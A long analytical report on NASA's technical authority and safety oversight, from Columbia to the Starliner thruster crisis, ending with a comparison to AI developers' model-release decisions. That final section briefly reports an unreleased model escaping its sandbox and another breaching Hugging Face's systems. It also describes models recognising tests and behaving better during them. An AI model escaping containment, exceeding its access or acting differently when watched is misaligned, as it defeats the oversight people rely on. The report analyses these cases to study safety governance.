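Tests at White Sands in New Mexico were more troubling. Engineers there reproduced the loss of thrust in a similar thruster and found that a Teflon valve part had heated up, swollen and restricted the flow of oxidizer. They also learned that the doghouses got much hotter than expected. Stich said the manufacturer had never seen this behavior in that thruster.

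This roughly explained what had happened, but NASA still couldn't predict when it would happen again. During the burn out of orbit, larger engines slow the capsule while the small thrusters keep it pointing the right way. Ken Bowersox, who headed NASA's space operations, said "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" before running into a problem.

Boeing and NASA both had the White Sands results but judged the remaining risk differently. Boeing had built models of the thrusters and was willing to bring the crew home on Starliner. NASA's managers gave Boeing credit for the models but did not trust their predictions enough to risk two lives on them. NASA's own program managers had also wanted a crewed return for most of the summer, so Boeing's financial interest alone does not explain its position.

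### The vote on August 24

NASA settled the question at an agency-level flight readiness review in Houston, with Bowersox in the chair. NASA (2024) had explained beforehand that this was the meeting at which officials would present and reconcile any formal dissents. Bowersox listed the organizations he polled, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (2024) reported them:

- the engineering, safety, and health and medical technical authorities
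- the NASA Engineering and Safety Center
- the Commercial Crew Program and the space station program
- the Flight Operations Directorate, which includes the astronauts
- the headquarters official responsible for the station and commercial activity in low orbit
- the directors of the Johnson, Kennedy, Marshall and Stennis centers

Everyone polled recommended bringing Starliner home without a crew. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center normally only advises, but here it was polled alongside the people with formal authority. Administrator Bill Nelson made the final decision, according to NASASpaceflight's *Boeing Starliner returning without crew* (2024).

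Wayne Hale, the former shuttle program manager, was "a little surprised" that nobody disagreed. Despite the one-sided vote, Bowersox and Stich both described the decision as very close, and Bowersox had thought until the last week that a crewed return might be possible.

Officials gave their reasons mainly as a group. Jim Free, the associate administrator, cited uncertainty about the physics inside the thrusters, and Stich told NASA that a crewed return needed "a higher level of certainty". On August 14, Russ DeLoach, head of Safety and Mission Assurance, had said the question was whether people felt they had enough data to make a good decision, and that most had answered that they needed "a little more work".

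By the final review, NASA treated uncertainty as a reason not to put the crew aboard, applying a burden of proof that it had dropped during Columbia's last flight. It could do so because the astronauts could stay on the space station and return on another spacecraft. NASA took two people off Crew Dragon's next mission, Crew-9, and left their seats empty for Wilmore and Williams.

For much of the summer, though, it had been less clear who had the burden of proof. Some people interviewed for the investigation felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said NASA had worked toward proving that Starliner could carry the crew. He thought the agency should have treated the capsule as "no-go for return" unless engineers learned how to prevent the failures,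 according to Briefly's *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

Treating the capsule as no-go by default and working toward a crewed return could have led to the same vote on August 24, but they would have put engineers in different positions in July. An engineer who asked for another week of testing would have delayed Boeing by a week under the first approach, but held up everyone's plan under the second.

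Formal dissent seems to have played little part in the Starliner decision. There were rumors of dissents in August, but according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), officials said that nobody had yet decided anything, so there was nothing to dissent from. This is a narrow view of the procedure, which also covers a refusal to do more analysis. According to the investigators, people disagreed over choices of this kind that summer.

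Starliner landed at White Sands just after midnight, Eastern time, on September 7. Two of the suspect thrusters ran hotter than expected but kept working. A separate thruster on the crew capsule failed. Officials said at the time that a backup had taken over and that the astronauts would have been safe on board. The investigators agreed that the backup had worked but pointed out that it was the last one, and that anyone aboard would have died if it had failed too.

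As with STS-121, the safe landing does not show that NASA had misjudged the risk. The failed thruster does not quite prove NASA right either, because investigators suspect that acid from leftover propellant corroded it, and engineers had spent the summer studying a different problem. NASA's refusal to fly the crew also kept them away from a danger that it did not know about.

### What the investigators heard

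In February 2025 NASA chartered an independent Program Investigation Team, which finished its report that November. NASA released the report on February 19, 2026. It is more than 300 pages long, and many technical details are redacted at Boeing's request or for legal reasons. The section on how people worked together is less redacted and draws on 66 interviews with staff, from senior managers to line engineers.

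The investigators named three root causes, none of them a piece of hardware:

- NASA's "hands-off" approach at the start of the contract left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the range for which they were qualified.
- The Commercial Crew Program's wish for two successful companies led it to accept more risk.

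NASA's investigative report, quoted at length in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), says that during the weeks in orbit, program and Boeing leaders kept signaling that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock. Many colleagues found this "premature and dismissive of unresolved technical concerns". The technical authorities, the station program and flight operations felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their input. It took "governance intervention" to ensure more analysis before the final decision.

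The technical authorities got their analysis, but their own position was apparently not enough to secure it, and someone else had to step in. The investigators also found that people thought the program's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and that this belief produced "organizational silence". DeLoach had used the same phrase on August 14, when he told reporters that he was "hyper-focused" on combating it. One person recalled colleagues asking "Why bother?" because the man in charge, whom the passage does not identify, was driving in one direction.

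Some interviewees blamed habits from the shuttle program. The program manager and the chair of Starliner's mission management team, among others, had worked in shuttle operations, where a damaged orbiter usually had to bring its crew home because they had no other way down. People with that background might see accepting the risk as the only option, even with a second capsule available. This is speculation about their motives, but it fits how late NASA began to discuss Crew Dragon in public.

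The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data between meetings. Several interviewees brought up unprofessional behavior without being asked. "There was yelling in meetings," one said, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in." Some people had their questions dismissed as "too detailed" or "out of scope", according to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*.

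Stich had given a different account in September 2024, when he told reporters that there had been tension but that it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". He may have been thinking of the last few meetings, since the investigators wrote that the atmosphere improved after Boeing changed some of its key people. Anonymous quotations can also make a few bad days seem typical of the whole summer. But the investigators also had survey results, in which the teams scored low on both organization and teamwork.

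Much of the anger probably came from confusion about who was in charge. The investigators found that the Commercial Crew Program, the station program and Boeing had overlapping roles in decisions. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had asked about this before the launch, and NASA had assured the panel that everyone understood who had authority over risk.

The report contains 61 recommendations. The investigators wanted qualification tests that better match real missions, more detailed data from the thrusters in flight, and better analysis of what happens when parts fail. They also wanted clearer roles and wider access to data. Their proposals for improving morale included a "stand-down day" for leaders and staff to discuss what had gone wrong, a written plan for rebuilding trust, and rotating people out of high-pressure jobs. Of all these changes, clearer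 roles would probably have done the most good in July 2024, because even people who treat each other well may not know which meeting will make the decision.

### A mishap, twenty months late

NASA's most serious class of accidents and near-accidents, Type A, covers events that cost at least $2 million, destroy a crewed vehicle, or involve an unexpected loss of controlled flight. Starliner unexpectedly lost controlled flight as it approached the station on June 6, 2024, but NASA did not declare a Type A mishap until it released the report more than 20 months later.

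The Type A label can make a mishap sound worse than it was. NASA's Type A mishaps include the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also a research plane's recent wheels-up landing, in which nobody was hurt. Isaacman said Starliner's costs had exceeded the Type A threshold by a factor of 100, which would be about $200 million, and he was careful not to compare the flight with the shuttle disasters.

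Declaring a mishap in June 2024 would have triggered an investigation under NASA's safety office. Without that declaration, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. The advisory panel found that the missing declaration also contributed to an "excessive" period in which "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear", according to Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*. NASA had treated Starliner's uncrewed 2019 test more strictly, classing it as a "high visibility close call", according to the agency.

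Isaacman wrote in his letter that concern for the program's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare a mishap. This may be the clearest case in the affair of a program's interests interfering with a safety decision. The rule set measurable thresholds and the costs were far above them, which left little room for engineering judgment.

### Isaacman's letter and Boeing's reply

Isaacman sent the letter to NASA's staff on the day of the release and read it to reporters. He called Starliner "less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles" but thought the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership. He wrote that NASA had approved "variances" (departures from requirements) from the beginning, accepted the vehicle and launched the crew. He promised "leadership accountability". When asked what that meant, he did not name anyone who would lose a job but said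 the failures went "right up to the administrator of NASA", who was then Nelson.

Isaacman's main charges match what the investigators wrote, although it is easier to be candid about a predecessor's decisions than about one's own, and he had flown twice on Starliner's competitor, Crew Dragon. Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, who had been at the agency for almost 20 years, was just as direct, saying of Wilmore and Williams, "The agency failed them."

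Boeing did not take part in the news conference. In a statement, it thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and wrote that it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes" that matched the findings. It also said it remained committed to having two companies fly NASA's crews. Boeing did not dispute the report or respond to the criticism of its leaders' conduct during the flight.

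### Did technical authority work?

The August decision can be counted as a success. All three technical authorities had a say, NASA turned down a crewed return that its contractor was prepared to fly, and Wilmore and Williams returned safely on Crew Dragon in March 2025. In 2003, engineers could not get a photograph of Columbia's wing, but in 2024 they got weeks of ground tests and a hearing before the Administrator.

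Because the August 2024 vote was unanimous, it does not show how much effect a technical authority's refusal has when the program disagrees. On STS-121, the chief engineer and the safety chief voted no-go against the program, and the Administrator launched anyway. In the Starliner case, the technical authorities probably had more effect earlier in the summer, when the program's leaders seemed ready to undock and others wanted more data. The delay gave White Sands time to produce the results that eventually persuaded the program too. If Crew Dragon had been grounded that summer, NASA might have had to use Starliner whatever the technical authorities thought.

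The launch is harder to defend. The contract limited what NASA's engineers could learn about Starliner, but they knew that thrusters had failed on both earlier flights and that the capsule could not survive the failures NASA required it to survive while leaving orbit. There had also been a warning about overheating since 2019. A technical authority could have cited all of this on May 29 as a reason to wait.

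It is less clear whether the technical authorities had doubts and gave way, or believed the case for flying. The finding that NASA lacked knowledge of the spacecraft suggests that they believed it. If so, a stronger veto would not have helped much, because nobody would have used it. The engineers needed better access to Boeing's data years earlier, and enough people to study it.

### Changes since the report

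NASA had already reduced its plans for Starliner before it released the report. It had originally ordered six crewed missions, but in November 2025 it changed the contract to a cargo-only flight followed by three crewed flights, with an option for two more. As of early February 2026, the cargo flight could have launched as soon as April. After the report, Isaacman cast doubt on that date and said he did not want "endless target launch dates". He also ruled out flying another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the causes of the failures and fully qualify the propulsion system.

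In a February 6 directive that reached beyond Starliner, Isaacman called for rebuilding NASA's "core competencies" and relying less on outside companies for engineering. That would address the missing knowledge investigators complained about more directly than any change in reporting lines, although hiring and training will take years. Isaacman was less worried about Artemis. He told reporters that NASA had bought its rocket in a more traditional way and that he had sent "second and third and fourth sets of eyes" to check the mission, according to Wattles in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*.

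Kshatriya has been both chief engineer and associate administrator since May 2026, which could matter in a dispute like the one over Starliner. The technical authorities got their extra analysis in 2024 because somebody intervened, and the associate administrator is one of the few people senior enough to intervene. If Kshatriya is a party to the next dispute, the only official above him is Isaacman, who still wants two companies flying NASA's crews.

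## Outside oversight and whether the arrangement drifted

Drift is the gap that opens over time between an authority's written powers and how people use them. For more than twenty years, NASA's rules have let a technical authority refuse a waiver. The wording of those rules would stay the same if engineers stopped refusing waivers or programs stopped asking for them.

The best evidence of drift would be many years of records showing how many waivers programs requested, how many the authorities refused, and how often a higher official reversed a refusal. A fall in refusals could just mean that the hardware had improved, but it would be more worrying if close calls stayed common. Weaker signs include programs using other paperwork to avoid asking for waivers, the loss of staff who do independent analysis, and one person holding two jobs that the rules were meant to keep separate.

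Griffin's redesign was not drift, because he changed the written powers openly. Missing a hazard is not drift either, since engineers can use all their authority and still be wrong. The first outside reviews are a useful baseline for distinguishing a weakness that was there from the beginning from a later decline.

### Twelve of fifteen

O'Keefe chartered the Return to Flight Task Group in July 2003, about five weeks before the Board published its report. Two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, led it. Its job was to judge whether NASA had met the intent of the 15 recommendations the Board wanted carried out before the next flight. The group called its work "strictly advisory" and refused to say whether the next flight would be safe, a judgment it considered NASA's responsibility.

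By the end of June 2005, the group had concluded that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The three it had not met called for stopping the external tank from shedding debris, strengthening the orbiter against impacts, and developing a way to repair its heat protection in orbit. The score makes NASA's progress look better than it was, because all three concerned the kind of damage that destroyed Columbia. The 12 it had met included having two people present whenever workers sealed a compartment, and storing photographs digitally.

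The failure on debris began with a bad requirement. Early computer models indicated that the carbon panels on the wing could withstand an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds, so the shuttle program told the tank project to keep impacts below that, and the project met the requirement. Tests later showed that the panels could not reliably withstand that much, but by then NASA had already modified the tanks, according to Crippen and colleagues.

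The Board had asked only that NASA prepare a detailed plan for the technical authority before the next flight. The Task Group accepted the plan on June 8, 2005, and judged the warrant system "fully consistent" with what the Board intended. Its assessment of NASA's progress was mixed. Some warrant holders would not be in place before the launch, and NASA had not settled how they would work with the safety office and the shuttle's systems engineers.

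The Return to Flight Task Group also described "a great deal of resistance" inside NASA. Some safety staff thought they were losing authority to the engineers, and the field centers argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters could. Griffin's redesign later gave the centers much of what they had argued for, though their opposition may not have caused the change, because Griffin had his own reasons for it. The group had written that the authority's durability would be one measure of NASA's willingness to change, but the version it approved did not last long.

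NASA also openly rejected the Board's advice to give the headquarters safety office direct command of the shuttle's safety staff, and kept those staff under the center directors. As a compromise, it gave the head of Safety and Mission Assurance authority over the selection, removal and evaluation of each center's safety director. Under the new plan, the shuttle program would approve about 70 percent of the shuttle's safety funding, mostly for contractors, down from about 99 percent.

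The Task Group sympathized with NASA's choice and counted the recommendation on organizational change among the 12 successes, even though it acknowledged that this part of the plan intentionally departed from what the Board wanted. NASA had never given headquarters direct command of the shuttle's safety staff, so headquarters could not later lose it.

### "Best effort"

Seven of the group's roughly two dozen members added a long annex to the report. They included Dan Crippen, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, and the astronaut Susan Helms. The seven thought that judging the recommendations one at a time gave too favorable a picture of how NASA was working, though they did not dispute the score of 12 out of 15.

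Crippen and colleagues complained mainly that "best effort" had replaced requirements, an attitude they summarized as "when you have done your best effort, you are good to go." Managers would announce a mandatory goal, find it too hard and then call it a target. Engineers often built hardware or wrote computer models before anyone had decided what these had to achieve, so there was no standard to judge them against.

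Some managers had come to see certification, the formal demonstration that a design meets its requirements, as optional. At a design review in February 2005, a senior program manager told colleagues that "items don't have to be certified to fly" and that they could get waivers for the safety certification if necessary. Nobody objected, although someone more senior was present.

The annex also describes how the program could get around the people who controlled waivers. Critics had repeatedly told the shuttle program that it had too many waivers, so it looked for other ways to record unmet requirements. The tank project put gaps in its certification into a "Verification Limitations Document", explaining that this would make waivers unnecessary. When it became clear that the tank would keep shedding dangerous debris, some in the program proposed a permanent waiver of the rule against it, while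 others proposed writing an "exception" into the rule. The program's documents contained 11 definitions of "waiver", 7 of "deviation" and 5 of "exception".

This matters because the power to refuse waivers is useful only when someone requests one. It also makes a low number of waivers hard to interpret, since a program can reduce the number by fixing its hardware or by changing its paperwork. But the annex describes practices from the warrant system's first months, so they are evidence of a weak start rather than later decline.

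Ice provided a more direct test. Engineers knew it could form on a liquid oxygen line on the tank and break off during launch. The program accepted some of the danger partly because earlier flights had not suffered critical damage. In the spring of 2005, Griffin, the new Administrator, intervened at a technical review and made managers treat the ice as potentially critical debris. NASA then delayed the launch to July to install a heater. The seven members thought Discovery might otherwise have flown with the danger unacknowledged. NASA had already issued warrants for all the shuttle's major systems by then, but in their account it was Griffin who forced the change.

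They also included a table of launch dates for STS-114, the first flight after Columbia. These are some of the dates NASA was working toward:

| As of | Planned launch | Days away |
|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2003 | April 3, 2003 | 51 |
| February 25, 2003 | July 21, 2003 | 146 |
| May 22, 2003 | December 18, 2003 | 210 |
| October 6, 2003 | September 12, 2004 | 342 |
| March 9, 2004 | March 6, 2005 | 362 |
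| October 29, 2004 | May 12, 2005 | 195 |
| April 29, 2005 | July 13, 2005 | 75 |

Ten days after the accident, NASA was planning to fly again in less than two months. Engineers told the Task Group several times that they would have chosen other solutions if the launch had not been 90 days away. For example, they picked a material for repairing tiles because it would be available soon, not because anybody thought it was the best. The engineers' complaint fits 2003 and early 2005 better than the period between, when NASA twice set a launch date almost a year ahead.

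The seven members admitted they were writing with hindsight, and they chose examples that supported their case. They also credited many engineers with excellent work. But they had watched NASA prepare for two years, and they finished the annex before Discovery flew, so they were not reacting to the flight. They thought NASA had got more people to speak up, "but not many more were listening."

### Foam on the first flight back

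Discovery launched on July 26, 2005, and a one-pound piece of foam came off the tank's PAL ramp. At about 210 miles an hour, a piece that heavy carries 1,500 foot-pounds of energy, the limit the program had given the tank project. The foam that hit Columbia was moving at least about twice that fast. Discovery's piece came off later in the ascent, when the air was too thin to slow it much relative to the orbiter, and it missed the wing.

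The Task Group had warned that the tank would always shed debris, "perhaps even pieces large enough to do critical damage". NASA had trusted the PAL ramp because of its good flight record, which was the kind of reasoning the annex criticized. NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year after Discovery landed.

The foam loss is poor evidence about the warrant system. NASA created warrants in a policy issued on November 23, 2004, and shipped a modified tank to Florida the next month. The new warrant holders had little chance to influence a design that was already finished. They could still have objected to the launch, but only if they had recognized a danger that the tank's engineers had missed.

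### The advisory panel after 2005

The Task Group suggested that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel take over monitoring the new authority. Congress then strengthened the panel's role. The NASA Authorization Act of 2005, which became law that December, required the panel to report annually to the Administrator and Congress on NASA's compliance with the Board's recommendations and on the agency's safety culture, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*. The panel's members visit centers and contractors, observe NASA's decision-making and hold public meetings.

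The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) describes leadership, risk management and safety culture as the panel's primary focus over the previous two years, although the panel also looked at technical work. This is the right focus for noticing drift, because a weak technical authority is a management problem long before it affects a particular valve or seal.

In *NASA's corrupt Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the space journalist Zimmerman sees the focus on management as a failure. He argues that Congress created the panel to find specific dangers and that the panel has not correctly identified one in twenty years. He also accuses it of going easy on Boeing while criticizing SpaceX, and of always concluding that NASA should have more control.

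He faulted the panel for finding nothing wrong with Artemis II, but the mission's heat shield then performed well, which makes that example weaker. His Starliner example is stronger. The panel commended NASA's handling of the flight in its 2024 report, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. A year later, the panel wrote that NASA's failure to declare a mishap represented "a diffusion of safety accountability".

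The panel published its praise the same month NASA set up the independent investigation, so it had not seen what staff would tell the investigators. The panel can be independent of NASA's managers and still depend on NASA for information. Before the launch, for example, it relied on the agency's assurance that everyone knew who had authority over risk. An outside panel that visits a few times a year may miss problems that staff are reluctant to discuss, including an authority that people have stopped using.

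### What the 2025 report found

The panel released its 2025 report on February 25, 2026. The panel's chair was Susan Helms, one of the seven who signed the annex in 2005. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the report sets out four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources, and sustained commitment from leaders. The panel was concerned that leadership changes, staff departures and uncertain budgets could make it harder for NASA to oversee its commercial partners.

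The panel was warning about conditions and did not conclude that technical authorities had given in to programs. None of its three formal recommendations was specifically about technical authority. They asked NASA to bring its contracting strategy under better control, rethink the Artemis III mission, and declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly.

The panel's recommendation on contracting is the most relevant here. NASA had bought spacecraft that were still in development on terms better suited to buying a finished service. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's finding that NASA's responsibility for managing risk was "at times at odds" with this approach. Panel member Katrina McFarland said that "uneven technical oversight and overreliance on contractor assurance" had weakened accountability for safety, according to ISS Tracker's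 *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. The panel wanted future contracts to give NASA the access and oversight that its responsibility for the crew requires.

The panel had raised a related point about four years earlier, when it asked NASA for clearer criteria for deciding whether to build a system itself, manage its development or buy it. NASA could have used such criteria before choosing contracts for its lunar landers and for the private space stations that will follow the International Space Station. NASA will neither own nor operate those stations, and the panel said the agency still had to work out its role and authority on them. Until someone decides which requirements apply on a station, a technical authority has little basis for refusing anything there.

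The panel also reported that budget cuts had pushed the current station "to the brink of safe operations". With fewer supply flights, spare parts and staff, a broken component that was once easy to deal with might now force astronauts home early. Technical authorities have little power over this kind of risk. They can refuse to waive a requirement, but a shrinking stock of spares may not violate one until something breaks.

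### NASA's reply

Isaacman welcomed the report on the day it came out. NASA quoted him as saying the agency was "already on the path to implementing change", including a new approach to deciding what to build and what to buy. He also planned to turn some contractor jobs into civil service jobs to rebuild NASA's own expertise. He did not say how he would keep the technical authorities independent of cost and schedule. He later asked for recommendations, made with the panel's advice, on strengthening them.

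The response on Artemis III was faster. The panel had concluded that the mission, as planned, could not be flown "with appropriate margins of safety", because NASA was trying to do too many new things on one flight. Two days after the report, NASA announced major changes to the Artemis program. Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence, since NASA had been discussing the changes for some time. The panel may have had some influence during those discussions, but it did not force a reluctant NASA to change course.

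NASA's reorganization in May 2026 made the first of the panel's four principles harder to satisfy, because Amit Kshatriya is both chief engineer and associate administrator. As associate administrator, he decides whether the most expensive and important projects may move to their next phase. Fifteen of NASA's 36 major projects were in that category in July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2026). Combining the two jobs clearly departs from the separation the Board wanted, though there is no public example yet of Kshatriya overruling an engineer to protect a schedule.

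### Fewer people to check

NASA lost 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of the total, after the administration told agencies to reduce their staff. NASA offered incentives to retire and froze hiring. The advisory panel expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest size since 1960.

GAO found that staff departures had affected 25 of the 36 major projects by July 2026. Engineers and safety specialists were among those who left. Remaining employees had taken on extra duties, and some projects had fewer experienced people to review technical decisions, according to Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026).

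These totals do not show how many of those who left held formal technical authority. The number may be small, since a program needs only a few such people. But they rely on many other engineers for analysis, as the warrant holders relied on their trusted agents. NASA can fill a vacant chief engineer's post in a day and still lack the specialist who would have told the new chief engineer that a test result looked wrong.

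A Senate Commerce Committee document quotes a whistleblower at NASA who feared that an astronaut would die within a few years. The document is openly hostile to the administration's budget plans and the whistleblower is anonymous, so it is weak evidence of how much the risk had risen. The document also describes a "culture of fear". If that is accurate, the formal dissent procedure may have become less useful even though NASA had not changed its wording.

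NASA announced in February 2026 that it would start hiring again. Congress had kept NASA's 2026 budget roughly level, but the President's request for 2027 would cut it by more than 20 percent, and GAO thought this made it uncertain whether NASA could hire the people it needed. New employees would also take years to gain the experience of those who had left.

A related check comes from standing review boards, which are groups of experts that examine a project at major milestones. In *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), the NASA Office of Inspector General reported that the agency could not be reasonably sure that board members were the best-qualified experts, had no conflicts of interest, and were properly trained. The office traced some of the problems to a lack of independent oversight after NASA decentralized these reviews.

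The best-documented example of a check weakening at NASA is the recent history of its standing review boards, which do not hold technical authority. NASA moved the reviews closer to the programs, and auditors later found that the agency could no longer vouch for the reviewers' independence. Griffin's redesign had also moved technical authority closer to the people who work on projects, but no comparable audit has shown that this had the same effect.

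### What the overseers can compel

Outside overseers cannot reverse a waiver or stop a launch. They differ mainly in who appoints them and how easily NASA can withhold information from them.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Access to information | What NASA must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to Flight Task Group (2003–2005) | Administrator | Asked NASA for it | Nothing |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Administrator | Visits, meetings and interviews | Nothing, but Congress receives the panel's reports |
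| NASA's inspector general | President, with the Senate's consent | Legal right to NASA's records; can subpoena company documents | Decide how to respond to each recommendation |
| GAO | President, with the Senate's consent, for a 15-year term | Legal right to NASA's records | Tell Congress in writing what it will do |

The Administrator thus chooses the people who advise most directly on safety. The panel's reports to Congress make it harder for an Administrator to hide bad news, and the 2025 report suggests that the panel's members feel free to criticize. But GAO and the inspector general are better placed to demand documents that NASA would rather withhold.

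An outside body entitled to a response from NASA cannot necessarily make the agency change. In May 2014, GAO recommended a separate cost and schedule estimate for the flight now known as Artemis II. That recommendation was still listed in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations to NASA* more than ten years later. The Task Group had even less leverage, and NASA launched Discovery a month after the group reported that three of the 15 recommendations remained unmet.

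An overseer with a checklist can also encourage an agency to satisfy the checklist. Crippen and colleagues complained that NASA sometimes submitted unfinished paperwork to find out "what it would take" for the Task Group to pass a recommendation. The Task Group was checking for a plan, which is much easier to produce than a habit of refusing bad waivers. This may be why it could approve a plan for independent authority while seven of its members saw managers treating requirements as optional.

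Congress could compel more than any of these bodies because it writes the laws and approves spending. After Columbia, it used this power to require annual reports on safety culture. In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 Annual Report*, committee chairman Brian Babin responded to the report by thanking the panel and calling for stronger accountability. A law setting a minimum budget for technical authority, or a fixed term for the chief engineer, would do more to protect that authority.

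### What eroded and what held

Since 2004, programs have not been allowed to waive a technical authority's requirement on their own. This rule stayed in place after the end of the warrant system, the retirement of the shuttle and the headquarters review of 2018. Engineers also kept a route to the Administrator outside the program's chain of command, and O'Connor and Scolese used it in 2006.

NASA deliberately left out or dropped some parts of the Board's design. It never gave headquarters direct command of safety staff, and Griffin ended both the experiment with a single authority for waivers and the fund that paid warrant holders. People can reasonably think these decisions were mistakes, but the written rules changed along with the practice.

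Commercial spacecraft provide the strongest evidence that the arrangement drifted. NASA's general rules left engineers with much the same authority over safety requirements as before, but its early contracts restricted what they could learn about Starliner and what they could tell Boeing. As a result, they had less knowledge to guide their decisions. The loss of staff in 2025 probably widened this gap between authority and knowledge, and it also affects spacecraft that NASA owns.

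It is much less clear whether engineers have become more reluctant to refuse waivers. STS-121 and Starliner are well documented because they were unusual, and an authority is more likely to weaken through hundreds of small decisions that nobody outside NASA hears about. The advisory panel could ask NASA to publish how many waivers programs requested each year, how many the authorities refused, and how many of those refusals higher officials reversed. It would also need to ask about exceptions, deviations and "limitations", or programs could improve the figures by renaming their waivers.

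## Who can stop an AI model release

The companies that build the most capable AI models regularly decide whether a product with uncertain dangers is ready for use. Like the shuttle program before 2003, they mostly set their own requirements and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models in existence. Developers train it on huge amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They don't design its abilities one by one, as engineers design a valve, so they have to test it to find out what it can do.

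A release decision is a developer's decision to make a model available to the public, selected customers or its own staff. Use by staff counts because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). An unreleased model also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

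### What developers test

Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks its models for sensitive information about five stages of development, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and checks whether the models can use tools such as online ordering. The testers use versions that rarely refuse, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

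Other tests check the safeguards. Specialists try to trick the finished model into helping with a dangerous task, or try to get past the monitoring that should catch them.

Alignment tests examine whether a model does what people want when it could do something else, such as lying about its work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. It also discusses "eval-awareness", a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, a problem NASA's engineers did not have when testing hardware such as valves.

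### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do depending on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

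OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

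The word "sufficiently" leaves more room for judgment than most of NASA's requirements, so a company can accept weaker safeguards without changing the text of its framework. When a shuttle manager lowered the safety factor for Columbia's booster rings, by contrast, anyone who saw the paperwork could tell that the requirement had changed.

The tests can also leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out, which puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming a model is safe. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one threshold for AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

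### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's decision process for a covered model runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study.
3. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes the protections, how well they work and the residual risk.
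4. The advisory group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards.
5. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 and had revised four more times by July. Until the rewrite, version 2.2 was in force. Under that version, releases were decided jointly by the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect members of its board.

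The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company gave three internal councils as examples of such governance bodies.

The table compares these roles with NASA's. Asterisks mark entries from Anthropic's version 2.2, and the Google column follows the February 2025 framework, which Google has since revised.

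| Question | NASA | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds? | Technical authorities, for safety requirements | Advisory group approves threat models; CEO decides on changes to the framework | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; board approves* | The company; no official specified |
| Who runs the tests? | Programs and contractors; the NESC can check | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Company staff; outside reviewers examine some risk reports | Company staff |
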